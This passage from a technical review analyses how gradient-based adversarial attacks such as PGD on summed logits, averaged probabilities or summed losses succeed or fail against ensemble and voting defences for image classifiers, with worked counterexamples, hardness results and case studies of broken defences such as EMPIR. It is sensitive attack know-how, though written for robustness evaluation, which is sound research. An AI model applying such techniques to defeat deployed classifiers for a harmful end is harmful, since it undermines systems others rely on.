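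One remedy is to stop pushing members that are already wrong. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) have the attacker lower a *reverse hinge loss*, which equals a member's margin while it is right and zero once it is wrong. They argue that fooled members otherwise bias the search away from promising regions. *Strength in Numbers* provides some evidence against this remedy. Clipping each member's loss weakened its attack on an ensemble of four networks, and the plain mean loss was the best of the variants that treated the networks separately. That ensemble averages probabilities, so making a fooled member more wrong still moves the average, whereas it wouldn't change a vote. But clipping may also have weakened the attack for a reason that applies to votes, since a member fooled by a tiny margin can easily become right again when later steps target the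 others, so some extra margin is useful.

### Softmax saturation

Summed logits saturate the softmax more easily as the number of members grows. With nine members, two classes and a margin of 2 for each member, averaging the logits gives a gap of 2 between the classes and $1-q_y = 0.12$, while summing them gives a gap of 18 and $1-q_y = 0.000000015$. In exact arithmetic, PGD would take the same step in both cases. But computers usually store these numbers in 32-bit floating point, where $q_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17.

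The gradient then disappears in two stages. First, the weight on the true class, $q_y - 1$, becomes zero while the rival's weight is tiny but positive. The attack continues to raise the rival's logit but no longer lowers the true class's, so its direction changes. At a gap of roughly 90 to 100, the rival's weight also becomes zero and the attack stops moving. It can stop earlier because backpropagation to the image multiplies these tiny weights by other small numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the first stage begins at a gap of only about 8.

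Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace much of the overestimated robustness in tests with cross-entropy to such errors. If the attacker multiplies the logits by $c$, the leading part of the gradient is

$$c\,(1-p)\,\nabla_x(z_{(2)} - z_{(1)}),$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two highest logits and $p$ is the top class's probability after scaling. Rounding adds an error of bounded size, so the relative error is smallest when $c(1-p)$ is largest. A large $c$ makes $1-p$ vanish, and a small $c$ shrinks the product directly. The remedy is to set $c = t/\Delta$ at every step, where $\Delta$ is the current gap between the top two logits, treated as a constant when computing the gradient. For two classes, $c(1-p)$ equals $\frac{t}{\Delta(1+e^t)}$, which is largest at $t \approx 1.28$. An earlier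 version of the method used $t = 1$, which is only about 3% worse by this measure. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Yu and colleagues got stronger attacks with the optimised scale than with plain cross-entropy or the earlier version.

Dividing a sum of logits by $n$ removes only the factor that summing introduced. Dividing by the gap also handles members that are very confident individually, and it gives identical steps for summed and averaged logits. A third option is to attack the difference $s_y - \max_{c \neq y} s_c$ directly, since it contains no softmax.

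With more than two classes, summing also changes the direction of the step in exact arithmetic. If one rival's average logit is 0.2 above another's, averaging gives the first 1.2 times the weight of the second, but summing over nine members gives it 6 times the weight. Concentrating on one rival can help against a vote, but summing favours the rival with the highest total logit, which may not be the one closest to winning the vote.

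Saturation is easy to rule out by experiment. *Strength in Numbers* did so by averaging its four networks' logits instead of their probabilities and attacking the result without a softmax. Robust accuracy was 48.7%, compared with 49.7% for the original ensemble under the strongest attack on it. Clean accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 87.6% to 86.4%, so the softmax had probably hidden very little of the ensemble's vulnerability.

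### Three members whose gradients cancel

Rescaling repairs the residual. It cannot help when the members' own gradients add up to zero, as they do in the following example. There are two classes and three linear members, whose margins after a change $\delta$ to the input are

$$m_i(\delta) = 1 + w_i\cdot\delta.$$

The weight vectors $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ lie in a plane, have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, so $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 0$. The margins therefore add up to 3 for every $\delta$, which means that the summed-logit surrogate always predicts the correct class and has zero gradient everywhere.

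The attacker can now change the input by up to 2.1 in L2 length. Under this limit, PGD divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. Because $w_1\cdot w_3 = w_2\cdot w_3 = -\tfrac12$, a step of 2.1 along $w_3$ lowers the first two margins by 1.05 each and raises the third by 2.1. The margins become −0.05, −0.05 and 3.1, and the vote is wrong by two to one. A step of the same length in the opposite direction gives 2.05, 2.05 and −1.1, so only the third member misclassifies the input.

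| | No change | 2.1 along $w_3$ | 2.1 against $w_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the true class | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of margins, to be lowered | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Summed loss on the true class, to be raised | 0.94 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| Summed loss on the wrong class, to be lowered | 3.94 | 4.48 | 4.63 |
| Averaged probability of the true class, to be lowered | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Median margin, to be lowered | 1 | −0.05 | 2.05 |

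PGD on the summed logits never leaves its starting point, so it succeeds only if a random start already breaks the vote. The three regions where that happens are tips at the edge of the allowed disc that together cover about 0.12% of it. An evaluator who uses only a few restarts would most likely report that the ensemble is robust on this input.

The summed loss has a gradient almost everywhere, but following it leads to a point that does not break the vote. The loss is $2\log(1+e^{0.05}) + \log(1+e^{-3.1}) = 1.48$ at the breaking point and $\log(1+e^{1.1}) + 2\log(1+e^{-2.05}) = 1.63$ at the opposite point. Along the edge of the disc, the loss is highest at the three points opposite the weight vectors and lowest at the three points along them, which are the centres of the regions that break the vote. Gradient ascent therefore ends where one member is badly wrong and the other two are correct.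 An ascent that starts very close to one of the three weight vectors can still pass through a breaking region, which testing the vote at every step would catch.

The targeted form ranked images correctly in an earlier example, but it does worse here. The loss on the wrong class equals the loss on the true class plus 3 at every point, because $\log(1+e^{m}) = m + \log(1+e^{-m})$ and the margins always add up to 3. Minimising the wrong-class loss therefore also minimises the true-class loss, which returns the attacker to the unaltered input.

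The averaged probability does rank the breaking point first, though it is still 0.64 there, above one half. Lowering the median margin also leads to the breaking point. Suppose members 1 and 2 have the lowest margins. The median is then the higher of the two, so the attack alternates between steps along $-w_1$ and $-w_2$. These directions sum to $w_3$, so the attack moves towards the breaking point and reaches it if the steps are small enough.

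### The auxiliary classifier

Most proven results on gradient attacks concern randomised ensembles, where the attacker's goal is easier because fooling a single member already lowers the expected accuracy. To change the outcome of a vote, the attacker usually has to fool a majority of the members.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, study expected-loss PGD on linear members with two classes. If member $i$ has weight vector $w_i$ and is drawn with probability $\alpha_i$, and the true label $y$ is +1 or −1, the gradient of the expected loss is

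$$g = -y\sum_i \alpha_i\lambda_i w_i, \qquad 0 < \lambda_i < 1,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the probability that member $i$ gives the wrong class. This is also the direction in which PGD would attack a single linear classifier with the weight vector $\sum_i \alpha_i\lambda_i w_i$. Their first theorem follows: every step of expected-loss PGD on the ensemble equals a step of ordinary PGD on such an *auxiliary classifier*. The proof needs only the fact that PGD uses the direction of the gradient and ignores its length, so the two attacks stay together if they start together. The auxiliary classifier changes from step to step as the $\lambda_i$ change, and it need not resemble any member.

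For example, take two equally likely members with margins of 1 and perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and let the attacker move the input by up to 1.2. Moving the full distance against the first member gives margins of −0.2 and 1, which halves the expected accuracy. Expected-loss PGD instead converges to the direction halfway between the two members' own best attacks, as does the summed-logit attack. There each margin falls by only $1.2/\sqrt{2} = 0.85$, to 0.15, and both members still classify the input correctly. More steps or a better optimiser would not help expected-loss PGD, because the summed loss is higher at this point (1.24) than after attacking the first member alone (1.11).

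The second theorem states that expected-loss PGD is not a *consistent attack*. Dbouk and Shanbhag call an attack consistent if, whenever all members are right on the clean input and some allowed change fools at least one of them, the attack finds such a change. The consistency of a loss, discussed earlier, is a separate property that concerns how the loss ranks images. Dbouk and Shanbhag also built ARC, an attack that is consistent for linear members. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Lattice Climber Attack*, later argued from the geometry of the problem that existing attacks on randomised ensembles lack at least one of two properties a good attack should have.

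### What a random start changes

The proof of the second theorem uses two opposed classifiers, $f_1(x) = w\cdot x + b$ and $f_2(x) = -w\cdot x + b$ with $b > 0$, each drawn half of the time. The clean input is $x = 0$ with label +1, so both members are right with a margin of $b$. A change $\delta$ to the input makes the margins $b+t$ and $b-t$, where $t = w\cdot\delta$. The L2 limit on $\delta$ lets the attacker choose any $t$ from $-2b$ to $2b$, and the attack fools one member whenever $|t| > b$.

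Dbouk and Shanbhag assume that the attack starts at a point where $t = 0$. Both members then have the same margin, so $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$, the two gradients cancel and the attack never moves. This covers every attack that starts from the clean input, but a start drawn at random from the allowed set has $t = 0$ with probability zero.

For the summed loss, a random start removes the problem. The derivative with respect to $t$ is

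$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,b-t}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{\,b+t}},$$

which is positive when $t$ is positive and negative when $t$ is negative. The attack moves away from zero on whichever side it started, fools one of the members when it passes $b$ or $-b$, and continues to the limit. So this counterexample depends on an exceptional starting point. The theorem doesn't, because in the example with perpendicular weight vectors expected-loss PGD ends at a harmless point from any start.

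For summed logits, a random start changes almost nothing. The sum of the margins is $2b$ for every $t$, so the gradient is zero everywhere and the attack stays where it began. It can succeed only if it starts at $|t| > b$, which is half the maximum. With a single input coordinate, this happens half of the time. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and in a ball of that dimension, a random point's component along any fixed direction is typically only 1/55 of the radius, so reaching half the radius by chance is practically impossible.

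The two opposed classifiers show that averaging logits is not always better than averaging losses. A footnote in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), which tested a mixture of two networks, recommends taking the expectation over the logits because it makes the attack more efficient. That may well be true for the networks it tested.

Restarts also help less than expected if the evaluator keeps the wrong one. On a randomised ensemble of two ResNet-20 networks, Dbouk and Shanbhag measured a robust accuracy of 61.10% with plain expected-loss PGD and 62.95% with ten random restarts, so the attack with restarts was slightly weaker. They explain that restarts guarantee a higher expected loss, but an input with a higher loss can be a worse attack than one with a lower loss. If the evaluator instead keeps the restart with the lowest actual accuracy, adding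 restarts never weakens the attack.

### Attacking the average

Perdomo and Singer claim that an attack on the average of several classifiers may be "arbitrarily ineffective". Their short analysis of linear members relies on two of the attack's faults described above: a few large margins can outweigh the rest, and members that are already fooled still influence the gradient.

A simple example justifies the word "arbitrarily". Suppose nine of ten members have margin $1+t$ and the tenth has margin $1-9t$, where $t$ is the signed distance along a fixed direction and $|t| \le 1.1$. The margins always sum to 10, so the gradient of their sum is zero, but moving to $t = -1.1$ fools nine of the ten members. With $n$ members built the same way, an attacker could fool all but one, while the summed-logit attack makes no progress.

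In this construction, expected-loss PGD succeeds when $t$ is negative at the random start, which is true of half the starts. Otherwise it fools only the tenth member. The summed loss is 6.70 at $t = -1.1$ and 9.94 at $t = 1.1$, so an evaluator who keeps the restart with the highest loss will discard the successful one.

The gap is smaller on trained classifiers but still large. Perdomo and Singer trained five linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones and blanked out a random 75% of the pixels for each, so that they relied on mostly different pixels. On 100 images, the best possible attack on the averaged classifier reduced the members' mean accuracy to 33.8%, while an exact search for the change that fools the most members reduced it to 12.8%. Each attack was optimal for its own objective, so the difference comes from the objectives. Much as in the example with perpendicular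 weight vectors, an attack on the average spreads its budget over all five members and falls just short of many of their decision boundaries.

They also attacked five standard ImageNet networks. Attacking the averaged logits reduced mean accuracy to 26.2%, and using a bounded version of the reverse hinge loss reduced it to 16.2%. This comparison is less controlled, because the first attack used a momentum method with about five steps and the second used PGD with 40. Some of the ten-point difference may come from the additional steps.

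The bounded version also matters in theory. In the 120-degree example, the plain reverse hinge losses add up to 3 on the clean input and 3.1 at the breaking point, so an attacker minimizing the total would prefer the clean input. The bounded version passes each margin through a sigmoid, which caps each member's contribution at 1. Its total is 1.39 on the clean input and 0.91 at the breaking point, so the attacker would correctly prefer the breaking point.

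### Computational hardness

Better surrogates exist, but no efficient method can be optimal for every ensemble unless P = NP. Two papers prove different hardness results for ensembles of linear members.

Perdomo and Singer prove that it is NP-complete to find an allowed change to the input that gives a randomised ensemble an expected error of exactly $B$. They start from Subset Sum, the problem of choosing some of a list of numbers so that they add up to a given total. Each number becomes the probability of drawing one member, and each member depends only on its own coordinate of the input. The attacker can therefore fool any chosen set of members, and the error equals the sum of their probabilities, so reaching exactly $B$ means solving Subset Sum. But an attacker normally wants the error to be as high as possible, which is trivial in this construction because changing every coordinate fools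 every member. The proof therefore does not show that maximising the error is hard.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) sketches an argument that finding the maximum itself is NP-hard. It assumes that all members are linear with no bias and equally likely to be drawn, and that the clean input is the zero vector. The attacker then looks for a vector $\tau$ that makes $\theta_k\cdot\tau$ negative for as many weight vectors $\theta_k$ as possible. This is the same as finding a linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on a set of points, which is known to be NP-hard. The paper writes the condition as $\theta_k\cdot\tau \le 0$, which $\tau = 0$ satisfies for every member, but the argument works once the inequality is made strict.

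The result also holds for majority votes, because adding members that always give the same answer changes how many ordinary members the attacker has to fool. An efficient method for deciding whether a given linear voting ensemble can be broken would therefore also decide, for any $k$, whether $k$ members can be fooled at once.

These results concern the worst case as the number of members grows, and most real ensembles have few members. Perdomo and Singer also prove that an optimal attack can be found in polynomial time for a fixed number of linear members. Each combination of the members' answers corresponds to a convex region of inputs, and the attacker can find the nearest point in each region by solving a standard optimisation problem. Three members and two classes give eight regions, so an exact search solves the 120-degree example immediately. The summed-logit attack therefore fails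 there because of its surrogate, not because the problem is computationally hard. The amount of computation grows quickly, since nine members and ten classes already give a billion regions, and for neural networks the regions are no longer convex.

The attack is also easy against any number of linear members if some allowed change fools all of them at once. PGD on the reverse hinge losses then brings their total as close to zero as the attacker wants, in a number of steps that depends only on the size limit and the desired precision. Any member that is still right has only a tiny margin left. The 120-degree example falls outside this case because its margins add up to 3, so they cannot all be negative.

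NP-hardness rules out a fast method that always finds the best attack, but a simple method may still break a particular ensemble on most images, so a defender cannot treat hardness as evidence of robustness. Deciding whether a single ReLU network has an adversarial example is also NP-complete, yet PGD routinely fools undefended networks on almost every image. An evaluator also cannot use hardness to estimate how far a measured robust accuracy is from the true one. Meunier and colleagues assume an approximately optimal attacker in their theory, but in their experiments they train and test mixtures of networks with gradients of the expected loss. Their measured gain of more than one percentage point over a single adversarially trained network therefore depends on an attack that can miss adversarial examples even when the ensemble has only two linear members.

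## Case studies: ensemble defences broken with averaged outputs

The counterexamples above use a few linear members, but simple averages have worked better on real networks. Of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, four combine the outputs of several networks or of one network run several times. Gradient attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all four. Only EMPIR decides by majority vote, so it is the only one that tests whether a smooth average can replace a vote.

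### EMPIR: a vote among three networks

A quantised network stores its weights and activations (the values passed between layers) in a few bits instead of the usual 32. Such networks often resist attacks better than 32-bit ones but misclassify more clean images. Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020), in *EMPIR*, tried to get both robustness and clean accuracy by having one 32-bit network and two quantised ones vote. In their CIFAR-10 ensemble, one quantised network has 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and the other uses 2 bits for both. The vote gets 72.56% of clean images right, compared with 74.54% for the 32-bit network alone.

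In EMPIR, neither the rounding inside the quantised networks nor the vote has a useful gradient. The released code already replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, as in BPDA. For the vote, Sen and colleagues averaged the gradients of only the members that had voted for the winning class.

While all three members classify the input correctly, this attack targets all three. Once it fools one member, it drops that member and targets the other two, much as the reverse hinge loss does. As with that loss, the dropped member can become correct again, and the attack may go back and forth without ever fooling two members at once.

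Sen and colleagues ran four attacks with this gradient. On CIFAR-10, three of them limited the size of the change to 0.1, about three times the common 8/255. The fourth, the Carlini–Wagner attack, has no fixed limit and searches for a small change that causes a mistake.

| Attack | 32-bit network alone | EMPIR |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 13.38% | 48.51% |
| FGSM (one large gradient step) | 10.28% | 20.45% |
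| BIM (PGD from the clean image, 40 steps) | 11.97% | 24.59% |
| PGD from a random start, 40 steps | 10.69% | 13.55% |
| Mean of the four | 11.58% | 26.78% |

The paper's headline gain for CIFAR-10, 15.2 percentage points, is the difference between the two means. But an attacker can choose the attack that works best, and including weak attacks raises a defence's mean. Comparing the lowest figure in each column gives a gain of only 3.3 points.

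The table also shows that one FGSM step did more damage to EMPIR than 40 steps of BIM under the same limit, although an iterative attack should normally do better. Tramèr and colleagues describe this pattern as a possible sign of gradient masking in their discussion of a different defence.

Their own attack on EMPIR began with the simplest loss they could think of. They averaged the members' class probabilities,

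$$\hat f_c(x) = \tfrac13\big(p_{1,c}(x) + p_{2,c}(x) + p_{3,c}(x)\big),$$

and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy of $\hat f$. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at a limit of 0.031. Every image within 0.031 of the original is also within 0.1, so EMPIR's robust accuracy at 0.1 can be no higher. The 13.55% that Sen and colleagues measured there was therefore about 12 points too high, or more.

Tramèr and colleagues changed both the loss and the number of steps, and did not measure the two effects separately. The original attack's weakness probably came more from its gradient rule than from its number of steps. At a limit of 0.1, each colour value has a range of at most 0.2, and the original 40 steps of 0.01 could cross that range twice.

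They knew that their loss was not consistent. Two members that agree on a wrong class are enough to change the vote, even if the third gives that class zero probability, so an image can break the vote without having a very high loss. They tried the simple loss before putting work into a better one, and were surprised that it worked. They leave open whether a consistent loss could bring the last 1.5% down to zero.

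The break also casts doubt on EMPIR's choice of voting over averaged probabilities. Sen and colleagues found that voting gave higher accuracy under attack in ensembles of more than two members. But they used every member's gradient to attack averaging and only some members' gradients to attack voting, so voting may have scored higher only because the attack on it was weaker.

### Probabilities, not logits

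The attack that broke EMPIR averaged the members' probabilities, but Devvrit and colleagues mistakenly cite it as a summed-logit attack. Both attacks replace the vote with a smooth average and then run PGD, but their gradients weight the members differently.

In the notation used earlier, the gradient for averaged probabilities is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i w_i\, J_i^{\top}(p_i - e_y), \qquad w_i = \frac{p_{i,y}}{\sum_k p_{k,y}}.$$

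This is the gradient for summed losses with an extra weight $w_i$, which is member $i$'s share of the total probability that the members still assign to the true class. With two classes, each margin gradient has a weight proportional to $p_{i,y}(1-p_{i,y})$. This product is largest when $p_{i,y}$ is one half and close to zero when the member is very confident, whether it is right or wrong. The attack therefore concentrates on members near their decision boundary.

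If three members have margins of −5, 0.5 and 3 and margin gradients of equal length, each attack divides its effort among them as follows.

| Attack | Member at −5 | Member at 0.5 | Member at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed logits | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Summed losses | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Averaged probabilities | 2% | 82% | 16% |

One member is already wrong, so the attacker needs to flip one more, and the member at 0.5 is the easiest to flip. Attacking the averaged probabilities puts most of the effort on that member. Attacking the summed logits puts two thirds of the effort on the other two members, and attacking the summed losses puts most of it on the member that is already wrong.

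The weighting can fail when members are very confident. A member with a margin of 20 gets a weight of about two billionths, which a computer may round to zero. If this happens to every member, the attack has no gradient to follow. Raw logits still provide a gradient, provided the attacker avoids softmax saturation.

The mistake matters most when the EMPIR break is cited as evidence. The break shows that PGD on averaged probabilities can defeat a vote among real networks. It is not direct evidence about summed logits, so an evaluator who relies on them cannot cite EMPIR as a precedent.

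It could also matter to anyone who repeats the experiment. Networks with different numerical precision may well produce logits on different scales, and the member with the largest logits would then dominate a sum. CrossMax, a later rule for combining members, is meant to prevent this. Neither team reports how large the EMPIR members' logits are, so such dominance is only a possibility here. Summed logits would probably still have broken EMPIR, because its members are so weak.

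Evaluators do not have to choose between logits and probabilities in advance. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, by Yao, Bielik and colleagues, presents a tool that searches over combinations of attack algorithm, loss and network modification, and can compute each loss from either logits or probabilities. Against one defence that rejects suspicious inputs, the search found a loss based on the difference in probability between the top two classes. The attack using this loss, together with two others, reduced robust accuracy to 39.54%, compared with 77.64% under AutoAttack. The search changed several things at once, so the improvement does not isolate the effect of using probabilities instead of logits, but it does suggest that a fixed choice can miss strong attacks.

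### Three more breaks from the same paper

The other three defences combine continuous outputs instead of counting votes. All the figures are for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | What it decides on | Limit | Reported accuracy | After the new attack | Surrogate needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Distance to a codeword | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% | Yes, for numerical reasons |
| Diversity-trained ensemble | Averaged probabilities | 0.01 | 48% | 0% | No |
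| Mixup Inference | Averaged logits | 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% | No |

**Error-correcting codes.** Each class has a codeword, a string of zeros and ones with one digit per member, and each member learns to output its digit of the correct class's codeword. One member might output 1 for cats, trucks and frogs and 0 for everything else. The ensemble answers with the class whose codeword is closest to the members' outputs. Because each member divides the classes differently, the designers hoped that an image that fools one would not fool the others.

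The original evaluation reported nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, which is impossible. With that limit an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten equally common classes. The designers took the steep fall in accuracy as the limit grew as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues took the same curve as evidence of gradient masking, because accuracy never reached zero.

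Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code. Each member's output went through a sigmoid, which squeezes it between 0 and 1, then a logarithm, then a softmax, and the cross-entropy loss applied another logarithm. This chain is numerically very unstable. They removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with a hinge loss, which compares class scores directly. Accuracy fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, and counted the attack as successful if it worked at any of the 100 steps.

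The attack therefore targeted a surrogate, though the surrogate did not stand in for a vote. Without the sigmoid, a member's output has no upper limit, so one member with an extreme output can outweigh the rest, as in a sum of logits. This could have made the attack fail, but evidently it seldom did.

The break applies to one design and its code. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) changed the architecture and encouraged more diversity among the members. They report that the resulting ensembles resist adaptive attacks better than ordinary ensembles of convolutional networks, but note that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable.

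The diversity-trained ensemble averages its members' probabilities. Two extra terms in its training loss reward uncertainty in the combined prediction and differences in how members distribute probability among the non-leading classes. Members can therefore agree on the leading class and still differ on the others. The averaged output is smooth, so an attacker can use its gradient directly.

The original attacks took ten steps of one tenth of the limit. Such an attack can move a colour value by at most the limit itself, while the box is twice that wide, so PGD from a random start may be unable to reach the far side. This may explain an oddity that Tramèr and colleagues noticed in the reported results: BIM, which starts in the middle of the box, tended to do better than PGD. They suspected that the attacks had simply stopped too early, and changed one setting after another:

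- Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%.
- Taking 50 steps lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. More steps made no further difference.
- Running the attack three times on each image lowered it to 7%.
- Adding the Brendel–Bethge attack lowered it to 5%, and repeating that attack on the remaining images lowered it to 0%.

The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the clean image, the opposite direction from PGD.

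Here the attack already used the defence's real output, and the measured accuracy was still 48 points too high. The step size, number of steps and number of restarts can cause an error as large as a surrogate can, so they are worth checking before blaming a surrogate for a failed attack.

Yao and colleagues later tested a version of this defence with a perturbation limit of 4/255, or about 0.016. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 4.14%, and the attack their search found reduced it to 3.94%. If they tested the same network, both automated attacks failed on some images that can be broken at 0.01, and therefore at any larger limit.

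**Mixup Inference.** The members of this ensemble are copies of a single network that see different blends of the input. Each copy receives 60% of the image $x$ and 40% of another image $s_k$, drawn at random, and the defence averages the logits:

$$\hat z(x) = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^{K} z\big(0.6\,x + 0.4\,s_k\big).$$

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a version in which $K$ is 15 and the other images come from classes the network does not predict for $x$. The designers hoped that blending would weaken the attacker's changes, both by scaling them down and by moving the input far from the point where they work.

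The defence classifies by averaging logits, so the summed-logit attack has no approximation error here, and the only difficulty is the random choice of images. The designers' adaptive attack ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. If each of those perturbations fails, there is little reason to expect their average to succeed. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the blends when computing each gradient and drew new images at every step. After 50 steps, accuracy was 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence, so blending added at most 1.4 points. They thought more steps or repetitions would probably lower accuracy further.

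### An ensemble that requires agreement

Three years earlier, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) had asked in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. One of their test cases was the ensemble from *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (Abbasi and Gagné, 2017), which counts votes but does not use an ordinary majority. Abbasi and Gagné had noticed that adversarial images of a given class are usually misclassified as one of only a few other classes. For each class, they listed the wrong classes that made up at least 80% of these confusions, then trained one specialist network on the listed classes and another on all the remaining classes. With ten classes this gives 20 specialists, and a generalist trained on all ten classes makes 21 networks.

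Each class is in the subsets of exactly ten specialists, so it can receive at most 11 votes, including the generalist's. If some class receives all 11, the ensemble averages the outputs of those 11 networks. Otherwise it averages all 21. It then rejects the image if the highest average is below a threshold. Abbasi and Gagné mainly discuss a threshold of 0.5. He et al. describe the case where all 21 are used as a majority vote, with the share of votes as the confidence. The vote count determines which average the ensemble uses, and that switch has no useful gradient.

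Suppose specialists give no probability to classes outside their subset. If a class gets only 10 of its 11 possible votes, those 10 networks contribute at most 1 each, and the eleventh contributes at most one half because it prefers another class. The average over all 21 networks is then at most $10.5/21 = 0.5$. Apart from exact ties, an image therefore passes the threshold only if all 11 networks choose the same class, so a successful attack has to fool all 11.

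He and colleagues set exactly that goal. They picked a random target class $y^*$ for each image and minimised

$$\lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + c\sum_{j\,:\,y^* \in U_j} J\big(F_j(x'), y^*\big),$$

where $U_j$ is the set of classes that network $j$ can name, $F_j$ gives its logits and $J$ is a penalty for not choosing the target. The sum covers only the 11 networks that can vote for $y^*$. This is a targeted attack with summed losses, the form that suits an ensemble best. If $J$ is a hinge penalty, which is zero once a network chooses the target, the sum reaches zero exactly when all 11 agree. The attacker never needs to differentiate the count, because unanimity settles it.

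The attack succeeded on every correctly classified image in a sample of 100 handwritten digits from MNIST. The average change had an L2 norm of 2.50, which for these 28 by 28 pixel images is a root-mean-square change of about 0.09 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. In 33 of the examples, the target was a class that attacks commonly produce from the original class. These examples needed a smaller average change of 1.86, even though the specialists were designed around such confusions.

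Fooling the ensemble took 81.2% more distortion than fooling a single network, so the defence did make the attack harder. The actual benefit may be smaller, because the figure matches a baseline of 1.38 from another experiment in the paper, which seems to have accepted any wrong class. The attack on the ensemble had to hit a randomly chosen class, which is usually harder even on a single network. He and colleagues left out the CIFAR-10 version because its networks were so inaccurate that the ensemble had low confidence even in clean images.

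### What a failed attack proves

EMPIR's robust accuracy is at most 1.5%, even though the attack's loss was inconsistent with the vote, because any adversarial example that fools the vote counts, however it was found. If the same attack had left accuracy at 50%, the ensemble might have been robust, the average might have approximated the vote badly, or PGD might have had the wrong settings. The 48% reported for the diversity-trained ensemble was due to wrong PGD settings.

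He et al. unintentionally provide another example in their attack on *feature squeezing*, a defence that compares a network's output on an image with its outputs on simplified copies and rejects the image if they differ too much. On CIFAR-10, fooling the network on a copy with fewer colours took an average L2 change of 0.945. Fooling the combined defence, which used that copy and two other versions of the image, took 0.601. The combined task should be at least as hard, because the outputs on all three versions must be wrong and also match closely. The attack on the single copy therefore most likely missed smaller changes that would have worked.

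Treating a non-differentiable step more faithfully does not always improve an attack, either. Reducing colours involves rounding, which removes the gradient. The main attack by He and colleagues ignored the rounding while computing gradients and checked after each step whether the rounded image fooled the network. They also tried searching directly among rounded images. On MNIST images with only two shades, both attacks succeeded every time, but the main attack changed the images by 3.86 on average, compared with 7.49 for the direct search. An evaluator should therefore try both kinds of attack and keep the better result for each image.

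### Why weak members make the surrogate work

Each of the three EMPIR networks is very weak on its own. The same 100-step attack, run on one network at a time, reduces accuracy to 0.98% and 1.06% for the quantised networks and 0.02% for the 32-bit one. The vote's accuracy of 1.5% is barely higher, so on almost every image the attack found a single change that fooled at least two members.

When the members are weak, the summed-logit attack can break the vote even though it uses part of its perturbation on a member it doesn't need to fool. Suppose three linear members have margins of 1 and perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, and the attacker can change the input by an L2 length of up to $r$. The summed-logit attack lowers all three margins equally, by $r/\sqrt3$, so it breaks the vote once $r$ exceeds 1.73. The best attack lowers only two of the margins, each by $r/\sqrt2$, so it breaks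 the vote once $r$ exceeds 1.41. The summed-logit attack therefore fails where another attack would succeed only when $r$ is between 1.41 and 1.73. No attack works below that range, and both work above it.

The perturbation limit is usually far larger than the change needed to fool an undefended network. He et al. needed an average L2 change of only 0.11 on CIFAR-10, while the corners of the box at 8/255 are 1.74 away from the original image. The comparison is rough, since the smallest L2 change need not fit inside the box, but it shows that an inefficient attack has ample room to succeed. For adversarially trained members, by contrast, the smallest change that causes a mistake is close to the limit on many images, and a 20% loss of efficiency can decide whether the attack succeeds on them.

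The surrogate also becomes more accurate when the attacker can push all the members to the same wrong class. If every member predicts the same class, that class has the highest summed logit and the highest average probability, so the surrogate and the vote can differ only while the members are split. An attack on weak members often gets past this split quickly.

For the summed-logit attack to succeed, the members must have weaknesses in common as well as being weak individually. In the 120-degree example, the margins add up to 3 everywhere, so the attack would stay at its starting point even if the attacker could change the input by a hundred times as much. He and colleagues measured shared weaknesses in three detectors, add-on classifiers that flag adversarial inputs to a CIFAR-10 network. Each column below shows how often examples built to evade one detector also evaded the others.

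| Detector tested | Built against Gong | Built against Metzen | Built against Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 51% | 21% |
| Metzen | 43% | 100% | 18% |
| Feinman | 96% | 92% | 100% |

Examples built against either of the first two detectors almost always evaded the third, Feinman's, as well. The reverse was uncommon, so Feinman's detector added little to the other two. He et al. then combined all three and rejected an image if any detector flagged it, a stricter rule than a majority vote. They attacked the largest of the three detector scores, and the average L2 change rose about 60%, from 0.11 for the network without detectors to 0.18, but they judged the altered images still indistinguishable from the originals.

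Of these defences, Mixup Inference is the only one that Tramèr and colleagues tested on an adversarially trained network, and the only one that kept much of its accuracy. Nearly all of that accuracy came from the network itself. Mixup Inference has no vote to approximate, so the case provides little evidence about how well summed logits work against a vote. Testing that requires an ensemble of individually robust members that decides by counting their votes.

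## Case study: the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence

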